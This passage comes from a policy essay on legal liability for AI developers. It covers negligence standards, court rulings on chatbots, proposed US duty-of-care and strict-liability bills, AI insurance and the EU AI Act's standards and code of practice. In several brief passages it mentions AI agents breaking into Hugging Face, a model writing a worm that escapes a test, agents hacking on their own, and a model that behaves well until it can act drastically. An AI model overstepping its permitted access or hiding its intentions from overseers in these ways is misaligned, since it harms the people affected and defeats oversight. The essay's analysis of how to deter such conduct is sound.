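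A safety statute can settle more directly whether a developer took reasonable care. If a developer breaks a law meant to protect people from the kind of harm that followed, van der Merwe and colleagues expect courts to treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. State laws that require safety frameworks could have this effect unless they rule it out. They would be of little help, though, to a plaintiff suing a developer that had followed a weak framework.

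### A developer's own promises and warnings

When few outside standards exist, a victim's lawyer will turn to the developer's own documents. American courts generally let jurors see a company's internal rules, but don't treat them as the legal standard of care. In Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright (2002), a woman who had slipped on a wet floor relied on the store's manual for dealing with spills. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had let the jury treat the manual as evidence of what ordinary care required. The court did not want to punish companies for holding themselves to a higher standard than the law does.

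Suppose two developers use the same test of dangerous biology knowledge. The first publicly promises to hold back any model that scores above 60, and the second sets its limit at 90. Each releases a model that scores 70, and each model helps someone cause the same harm. Legally, both took the same care and should face the same verdict, but jurors will probably be harder on the first developer because it broke its promise. That developer may also face claims that the promise misled the public.

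But the strict developer's promise is also evidence against the lax developer, since it shows that a competitor thought a score of 70 was dangerous and that holding back such a model was practicable. If the strict developer had kept its promise, its model could not have hurt anyone, so a strict commitment raises the risk of liability mainly for a firm that breaks it. A firm that keeps its commitments can use them as evidence of care, but this won't protect it if they were too weak.

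A drafter who wants developers to publish strict commitments could reduce the penalty for ambition with a clause like this one (the wording is invented):

> A court shall not treat a developer's published commitment as setting the level of reasonable care. If the developer broke the commitment without recording a good reason at the time, the court may consider that as evidence of carelessness.

A developer is normally not liable for harm it could not have foreseen, but a warning from its own staff makes that defence hard to use. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about companies' public statements. Many frontier developers acknowledge that people might seriously misuse their models, so they can hardly call all such misuse unforeseeable.

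A warning is most damaging to a developer if it specifies a precaution. If an engineer wrote that a test environment could reach the internet and that someone should disconnect it, the jury can consider a specific, easy step that the company didn't take. Many warnings from the AI industry don't specify a precaution. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such a statement helps to show that the developer foresaw a danger, but not what a careful developer would have done about it.

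Expert testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o's flattering update before its release. A victim's lawyer would present this as a warning that OpenAI ignored. OpenAI could reply that testers often have vague doubts, and that the results of its standard tests looked good. A jury that knew how the update turned out might give that reply less weight than it deserved at the time of the decision.

### What AI cases have decided

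In May 2025, a Georgia state court issued one of the few rulings on whether an AI developer had taken reasonable care. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl doubted the claim at once and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

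*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes what the court said about negligence in Walters's suit against OpenAI. The judge found that Walters had produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a model that OpenAI knew would make things up. The judge rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been.

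According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the judge found that OpenAI's expert had shown that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters offered no expert to dispute this. Goldman, a law professor, objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may struggle to.

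That objection is a good one, but the ruling may not apply far beyond defamation. Loeb & Loeb explain that negligence in defamation depends on what a publisher with the profession's typical skill would do, a test closer to the one in Bolam than to the one in The T.J. Hooper. In a physical injury case, a victim could argue that the whole industry was careless. Walters also lost on two other grounds, because Riehl had not believed the statement and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

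Two days later, a federal judge in Florida ruled in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's teenage son Sewell had died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the company's chatbot app. The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

She let most of the claims go ahead. On negligence, she held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app, and so had a duty to reduce that risk or see that others took sufficient precautions. On product liability, she allowed Garcia to sue over design features such as the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

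Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI chatbots. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious and treats whether the chatbot was a product as an open question. That caution seems justified, because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could proceed.

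The ruling also shows how internal warnings can be used against a company. Garcia, who was also suing Google, alleged that its internal reports had revealed dangers in LaMDA, the model she said Character Technologies had built its chatbot on. The judge held that, if true, this could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective.

The case settled before any court decided whether the design was defective or the companies had been careless. The vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment. This is a serious weakness of negligence as a way of regulating a new technology, because each settlement removes a chance for a court to say what reasonable care requires.

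Many more suits are pending. National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs in the grouped California cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its flattering design would affect users' mental health and physical safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October. The states coordinated their suits but filed separately, so courts could reach different answers about the same product.

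A court may dismiss a suit without deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In October the widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court finds that OpenAI owed no duty, it will not need to decide which safeguards a careful developer would have used.

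States already differ over whether gun makers are liable when criminals misuse their products, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect a similar division over AI. A developer is probably easier to sue when no criminal is involved. Their 2024 article describes a hypothetical company whose model writes a computer worm that escapes from a test and damages machines around the world. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was fairly similar. A court in such a case could ask whether the developer had properly isolated the test environment from the internet, a precaution that security engineers have understood for decades.

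### The Senate's proposed duty of care

In September 2026, US Senators John Thune (the Majority Leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government check whether AI developers were taking reasonable care before anyone is hurt. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

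The details of the Senate AI bill were still under negotiation, and Rozen could not establish what would count as reasonable. No text had appeared by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill was also unlikely to pass, since President Trump said that day that existing powers were adequate.

Though the proposal borrows its central phrase from negligence, it would work quite differently.

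| | Negligence suit | Reported Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When someone examines the care taken | After an injury | Whenever the Secretary asks |
| Who judges it first | Usually a jury | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who has to produce evidence | The victim | The developer |
| What the judgement covers | The conduct that led to the injury | The developer's current precautions |
| Possible result | Damages | The government may block a release, and the developer may challenge this in court |

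Nobody would have to prove that a missing precaution caused a particular injury, and hindsight could not distort the decision. The duty would also apply to disasters too large for any company to pay for. Because the Secretary could question every developer covered by the law, officials could find out if four of them used a safeguard and one did not, which a jury might never learn.

But the Secretary would still not know whether the $20 million test cuts the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points or 0.5. This uncertainty helps the developer in a negligence suit, but hurts it if it has to prove that its steps are reasonable. Taken literally, the duty could then require every precaution that might be worth its cost, and no developer could ever show that it had done enough.

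In practice, the Secretary would probably ask for documents showing that the developer had studied the risks and had sensible reasons for its choices. The duty of care would then be a management duty, with an official judging whether the plan was adequate. This improves on laws that let the developer judge adequacy, but it gives the official wide discretion. If the Secretary never explained what was reasonable, the system would have the same faults as an approval gate with no published criteria.

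A drafter could make the request for proof more definite with wording such as this (also invented):

> On request, a developer must give the Secretary its estimate of each catastrophic risk, the evidence for that estimate, and its reasons for rejecting any precaution that its own staff or another covered developer has proposed or used. The Secretary must state in writing whether those reasons are adequate and publish a summary that omits dangerous details.

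This approach uses the Hand formula to organise the evidence but does not assume that anyone can calculate the answer. The published summaries would also build up a body of decisions on what care requires, which courts cannot do when cases settle. But the developer's list of rejected precautions would be very useful to a victim's lawyer, so Congress would have to decide whether courts could see it. Keeping the list out of court would encourage developers to be candid, but it would also remove some of the best evidence of carelessness.

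Other proposals aim to find the missing facts or bring more cases to court. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants experts at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help develop biological or nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers the principles she published on 7 October. On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More suits would give courts more chances to define reasonable care, if some ended in a reasoned ruling.

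The Senate proposal could also reduce the number of lawsuits, depending on its wording. It would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, possibly including the design of nuclear or biological weapons. Negligence is mostly state law, so the Senate would have to specify whether victims could still sue. ARI and its allies asked the Senate to leave states free to add their own protections.

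Congress would also need to decide whether a developer that had satisfied the Secretary could still be negligent. Courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about making it a complete defence. That advice seems sound here, because one of the developer's engineers may write a warning after the Secretary has accepted the developer's evidence.

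## What firms do when the standard of care is uncertain

A developer has to choose its precautions long before a jury decides whether they were enough. Because few AI cases have been decided, its lawyers can't tell it exactly how much care a court will demand. Economists have shown that this uncertainty can make firms either more or less cautious, depending on how much taking extra care improves a firm's chances in court.

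### Too much care or too little

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the standard analysis. The algebra also appears in a 1985 working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. In an invented example to illustrate the analysis, a developer can take low, middle or high care with a new model. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Care | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
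|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Middle | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 16 | 15 | 31 |

Middle care is best for society. High care costs another 6 and prevents only another 5 of harm.

The developer chooses based on what it expects to pay, which is the cost of its precautions plus the expected harm multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable.

| Legal position | Low care | Middle care | High care | Developer's choice |
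|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and everyone knows that courts require middle care | 40 | 10 | 16 | Middle |
| Negligence, with chances of liability of 100%, 50% and 0% | 40 | 20 | 16 | High |
| Negligence, with chances of liability of 30%, 25% and 20% | 12 | 15 | 19 | Low |
| Strict liability | 40 | 30 | 31 | Middle |

If the chances of being held liable at low, middle and high care are 100%, 50% and 0%, moving from middle to high care costs the developer 6 but removes a 50% chance of paying 20, which saves it 10 on average. It therefore takes more care than society wants. If the chances are 30%, 25% and 20%, moving from low to middle care would cost 10 and prevent 20 of harm. But because the developer would probably escape liability at either level, its expected damages would fall by only 7, so it stays at low care.

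Calfee and Craswell express this as a formula. L is the expected harm, F is the chance of being held liable, and L′ and F′ are the rates at which they rise as a firm takes less care. A firm that takes slightly less than the best level of care gains (1 − F) × L′, because it probably won't pay for all of the extra harm. It loses F′ × L, because it is now more likely to have to pay for all the harm. The firm takes too little care if the gain is larger and too much if the loss is larger. The two need not cancel out even if courts are right on average. In one of their cases, firms are likely to take too much care even though the courts' errors are evenly spread around the best level.

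A single duty of reasonable care could lead an AI developer to do too much of some kinds of safety work and too little of others. An age check or a crisis helpline is easy to show to a jury, so it may reduce the chance of losing a case more than it reduces harm. Better isolation of a test environment, or research into a model's aims, may prevent much more harm but hardly reduce the developer's legal risk, because victims are unlikely to bring or win lawsuits over that harm.

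A court could try to correct the developer's incentives by changing the damages. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the chance of liability, so that a firm with a 25% chance of paying would owe four times the harm. In the example where the developer takes low care, doubling the damages moves it to middle care, and quadrupling them moves it to high care. In the example where it takes high care, the court has to halve the damages. A judge who didn't know which situation the developer was in could easily make its incentives worse.

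Making a negligent firm pay only for the harm that reasonable care would have prevented removes the pressure to take too much care, but firms may still take too little. This rule is also hard to apply when more care would only have made a single large accident less likely, because nobody can tell which part of the harm resulted from the lack of care.

Firms dislike this uncertainty too. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and accept less favourable ones for the sake of clarity. So frontier developers may not want a vague duty, even though they can cope with one.

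### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer in the example chooses middle care, and no court has to decide what reasonable care is. The developer pays for whatever harm remains, so its costs are the same as society's. This is attractive where techniques are unproven, because neither the legislature nor the jury has to know which ones work.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law can give AI developers too little reason for caution. Suppose a developer carries out all the usual fine-tuning and testing, and someone then gets past the safeguards and runs a huge scam. The developer probably wasn't negligent, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. When a field's safety problems are unsolved, the best known practice may not be good enough. The right decision may be to hold the model back until safeguards improve,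 but a developer that is liable only for falling below current practice has little reason to do that.

Courts also tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Weil expects courts to be similarly reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained or released a model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to account for the risk of training or releasing the model, and no jury has to decide whether it should have done so.

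Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or recording risks if the records could later help prove negligence. Under strict liability, ignorance does not protect developers, because they must pay for harm whether or not they knew of the risk.

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is. Frontier AI development is a plausible candidate on most of these factors, since only a few companies do it and care can't remove the risk, but its large potential benefits count against it. Courts are slow to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability on this basis to a dangerous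 object once it has left the maker's control. A developer that publishes its model's weights would therefore have a good argument for being exempt.

A legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, declares frontier development abnormally dangerous. It covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does over $1 billion of damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Each developer that contributed to the AI model could owe the full amount and would have to recover the others' shares from them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. Companies that only use the model would be exempt, and developers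 couldn't shift the cost to them by contract.

### When the developer doesn't know what works

The example assumes that the developer knows the expected harm at each level of care. Strict liability moves the decision about care from the jury to the developer, but the developer may still lack that knowledge. If it wrongly believes that low care leaves expected harm of only 25, it compares totals of 25, 30 and 31 and chooses low care.

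Competition can make this worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgement is irrational. The threat of damages won't deter a company that is sure it will never have to pay them.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that it at least lets a developer profit from discovering its mistake. In the example, correcting the mistake would be worth $10 million to the developer, because its true cost would fall from $40 million to $30 million. The developer is also better placed than a jury to run the experiment. This is a good reply for precautions that a company can test on its own models within a few months, but it is weaker for basic research, because rivals can use the results without paying for them. Weil accepts that firms would underinvest in such research even if they expected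 to pay for all the harm they cause, and suggests prizes and subsidies.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the expected harms in the example come from a possible $1 billion disaster, with a probability of 4% under low care, 2% under middle care and 1.5% under high care. A developer with $400 million can lose at most that amount, so its expected costs, including spending on care, are $16 million, $18 million and $22 million, and it chooses low care. Any developer worth less than $500 million would make the same choice. The largest AI companies could survive a $1 billion judgment, but none could pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit liability when the sums are enormous.

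Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. If a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might qualify. Whether this is enough depends on how often near misses occur. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure. With only ten, they probably couldn't, and he would then consider requiring official approval before release. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do something drastic would produce no near misses.

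This answer also loses part of strict liability's appeal, because a court setting the punitive damages would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe that didn't happen. The FRONTIER Act would require its assessors to make the same kind of guess, and a jury is no better equipped than they are to make it.

The Future of Life Institute's bill mostly applies strict liability only to harms so large that companies begin to run out of money to pay for them. An incident that kills nobody and costs $5 million would usually fall outside it, however alarming. The bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance. Applying strict liability to smaller harms as well would do more to change developers' behaviour, because they can pay for those harms and learn from them.

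### Causation and lost benefits

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm. A person whose bank login was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, or which developer's model it was. If victims can trace only 40% of the harm to the model, the developer's expected costs in the example are again 16, 18 and 22, so it still chooses low care.

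The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of its bill that victims can't prove negligence when the relevant choices are known only inside a few laboratories. That is true, and strict liability would help. But the records of what a model did are often available only inside those laboratories too. A legislature could require developers to keep logs of their agents' actions and hand them over in a lawsuit. It could also presume that the model caused the harm if the logs are missing. These measures would help most when an agent acts on its own, because its actions leave a record, and less when a person uses a chatbot's advice months later.

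Another objection to strict liability is that it could stop useful work. A developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, since patients may gain far more from a new drug than the AI company earns from it. Weil replies that customers would accept higher prices, and that liability would slow development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits. This reply is incomplete because nobody pays the developer for benefits to people who aren't its customers. The objection applies less to dangerous features that bring little benefit, such as a model's tendency to hack outside a test.

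### Insurers as authors of safety requirements

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reason to find out which precautions work. If it covers the whole $1 billion disaster and charges premiums equal to the expected harm, the developer pays 40 for cover with low care and 20 with middle care, so spending 10 on precautions cuts its premium by 20. The insurer's conditions for the lower premium work like a safety rule, and the insurer can change them at the next renewal. An old precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, which inspected the boilers it insured.

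The arrangement fails if the insurer can't see how much care the developer takes, because the premium is then the same either way and the developer saves money by skipping precautions. Boilers were numerous and similar, and they exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from the failures, while an insurer of frontier models has few customers and no record of catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think insurers' ability to supervise their customers is often overstated. They also note that insurers usually insist on capping their coverage, which leaves the largest harms uncovered.

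So far insurers have mostly dealt with ordinary errors. In 2025 Armilla, a company that arranges AI cover through Lloyd's of London, began to offer policies that pay if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy is close to a performance standard written by an insurer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, which includes tests by outsiders for faults such as data leaks and false answers. Both products are aimed mainly at businesses that sell or use AI systems, and neither gives frontier developers guidance on preventing a biological attack.

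Other insurers have been trying to exclude AI risks from their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley had proposed a clause excluding claims over almost any use of AI, and that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet. The newspaper had earlier reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is small compared with the claims it might face.

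An insurance exclusion doesn't tell anyone which precaution to take, but it may still have some effect, because a hospital or bank that can't insure an AI agent has a reason to demand better evidence of safety or a promise of compensation from the developer. Insurers can only write good requirements once they know what reduces losses, and for rare catastrophes they lack that evidence, as everyone else does. A law that made insurance compulsory could force insurers to look for it, or could lead them to refuse cover and so stop development altogether.

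### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

Some people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation support liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But existing law leaves the standard of care uncertain, and few precedents address how to divide the blame between the developer and the business that used its model.

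The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

| Proposal | Who would pay, and for what | Would a court have to judge the care taken? | Stage |
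|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm caused by their agents | No | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and users, for hacking by AI agents | Yes | Senate bill, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective AI products, and some businesses that change or misuse them | For some claims | Senate bill, 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers, for foreseeable harm | Yes | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 |
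| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers, for catastrophes | No | Model bill for states, July 2026 |

Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, proposed the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties (people who never used the product) to sue. The argument for strict liability is strongest for them because they have no contract with the developer and cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer model.

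Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy take a narrower approach. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Stanciuc, the resulting bill covers developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, and is harder to prove than negligence. Under either test, a court would still have to decide which limits a developer should have used. At the Senate hearing on the plan, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

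The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would settle whether AI systems are products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), it would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and strict liability. A business that deployed the system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, a sensible condition that keeps victims from being left with a bankrupt defendant. Victims claiming defective design might still have to identify a safer alternative, which is hard to do for a frontier model. The Trump America AI Act would instead rest on a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty would make more developers liable without specifying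 how much care is enough.

### Whether lawsuits have changed what AI companies do

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that uncertain liability can lead to too much care. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states that limited malpractice claims with states that didn't. Where states had directly limited liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial rise in deaths or complications, so the extra treatment had apparently protected doctors more than patients.

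The evidence on AI companies is much thinner and comes mostly from chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. In October Character Technologies, which several families had sued, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies chose measures that a jury would immediately understand. The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies. Character Technologies itself cited news reports and questions from regulators.

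Legal threats can produce crude precautions too. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims that he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking the name prevented the false claim, but it also blocked true statements that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI didn't fully explain the list of blocked names, so the link to the threatened lawsuit is likely but not certain.

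There is almost no evidence of how firms respond to an uncertain standard of care for catastrophic risks. The leading developers began testing their models for help with biological weapons and hacking before anyone had won damages over either, so past judgments can't explain those precautions. The developers may have feared future judgments, worried about the danger itself, or wanted to head off regulation, and their public statements don't separate these motives.

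## Combining the tools and revising them as knowledge grows

There is so little evidence of how developers respond to an uncertain duty of care for catastrophes that a legislature would be unwise to rely on liability alone. It can use a different tool for each part of the problem and set dates for revising the tools. The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to combine tools in one law, and some of its parts arrived much later than others.

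### Laws, standards and a late delivery

For high-risk systems, the Act sets broad requirements and relies on technical standards for the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write these standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. The authorities then presume that the provider's system meets the Act's requirements.

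This division of labour is sensible in principle. Legislators set the aims, engineers work out the methods, and the Commission can refuse a weak standard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators who delegate details should keep this kind of control.

The standards were due in August 2025, but by that April the standards bodies expected to finish them in 2026 (Euronews, 2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver them by the end of 2026, and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the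 delivery date for several standards, 20 months after the original deadline.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026, whether or not the standards existed. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. If the April date holds, the Commission and the companies will have seven or eight months to review the standards, list them and adapt stand-alone systems. The Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are late again.

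The EU could have let the broad requirements take effect without the standards. Frontier developers might have coped, but most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized. A firm of 30 people can't easily work out how representative its training data has to be. The postponement was therefore defensible, although it makes job applicants wait another 16 months for protection from biased systems.

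The exemption for older systems is harder to defend. A company that puts a high-risk system on sale before the new date can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.) So a company with a mediocre product has a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements.

### What the code of practice leaves to the developer

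The EU set out the details of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in nine months, and the Commission published it in 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is optional, and developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Developers can rely on the code if the authorities have assessed it as adequate, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

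The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is mostly a management duty, with some prescriptive rules on security.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | It must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation | Which other risks its model poses |
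| Acceptable risk | For those four, measurable tiers based on abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where the tiers lie and how large a safety margin to add |
| Safeguards | They must stand up to people trying to defeat them | Which ones to use |
| Security | A list of controls, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of stored weights | Which attackers to defend against, and whether to use other controls that achieve the same aims |
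| Outside testing | Independent evaluators, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already assessed | Which evaluators to use |
| Revision | A fresh assessment of the safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or near miss casts doubt on it | What to change |

This division fits the evidence quite well, because the chapter is most specific about ordinary security and least specific about how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that developers have to fix their criteria in advance and so can't loosen them just before a release. But a developer may also update its framework, which weakens that protection. It would have to record its reasons and send the new version within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials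 would see the change, but they would still have to object to it.

Other drafters could copy two features of the chapter. The security duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so it ends without a repeal once stealing the model would no longer matter. Many measures also require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so those requirements can rise as methods improve. But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and developers will often know more about it than the AI Office does.

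The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They also asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. This may be their most important request, because the code leaves so much to developers that its value depends on officials who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one.

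### When to turn a principle into a rule

A drafter who starts with principles, as Schuett and colleagues propose, needs to know when to make each one more specific. A statute can specify in advance what evidence is required for that change.

Before requiring a technique by name, a legislature could wait for three studies comparing models trained or run with and without it. At least two independent teams should have done the studies, on models near the frontier, and the protection should have survived serious attempts to break it. Removing dangerous training data doesn't yet meet this test, because the strong result came from small models and Moonshot's result on a very large one was partial. Researchers should register their studies beforehand, because otherwise a company could fund ten and publish only the three that favour its product.

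A limit on a test score needs evidence that the score predicts harm. For biology, this might mean several laboratory trials in which novices got further with higher-scoring models. The single inconclusive trial of 2025 is far from enough. For misuse filters, the misuse they fail to block should provide this evidence within months.

Agreement among firms is much weaker evidence, as the history of forced password changes shows. But it does show that a practice is affordable, so it can justify requiring a cheap practice or paying for a proper study.

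An incident can justify acting faster. After "nudification" apps spread, the European Union banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider that didn't design its system for this purpose breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation gives examples of safeguards, such as data cleaning and refusal training, but doesn't require any of them.

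A good response to an incident is to specify the required outcome and leave the method open, because it is often unclear which precaution would have prevented the incident. If a legislature requires a specific technique straight after a disaster, the requirement should lapse after a year unless the regulator confirms it with evidence.

The National Academies committee suggests that regulators and companies track near misses where disasters are too rare to count, but it warns that these may not correlate closely enough with the risk of a major accident to support an enforceable limit. A rise in near misses therefore justifies a review more than a fine.

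The law may also need to become less specific. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, since the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, so they have even more reason to expect mistakes in their early rules. One sign of a mistake would be half the developers asking to use a different method from the required one.

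### Principles that never harden

A plan to add detail later can easily fail, because developers benefit from keeping their discretion, officials have more urgent work, and someone can always say that more evidence is needed. For example, guidance might have made the AI Act's duty to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy more precise. In 2026 the EU instead replaced that duty with one to take measures that support AI literacy, and added that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level. The EU also removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through implementing acts, which are binding measures that need no new legislation.

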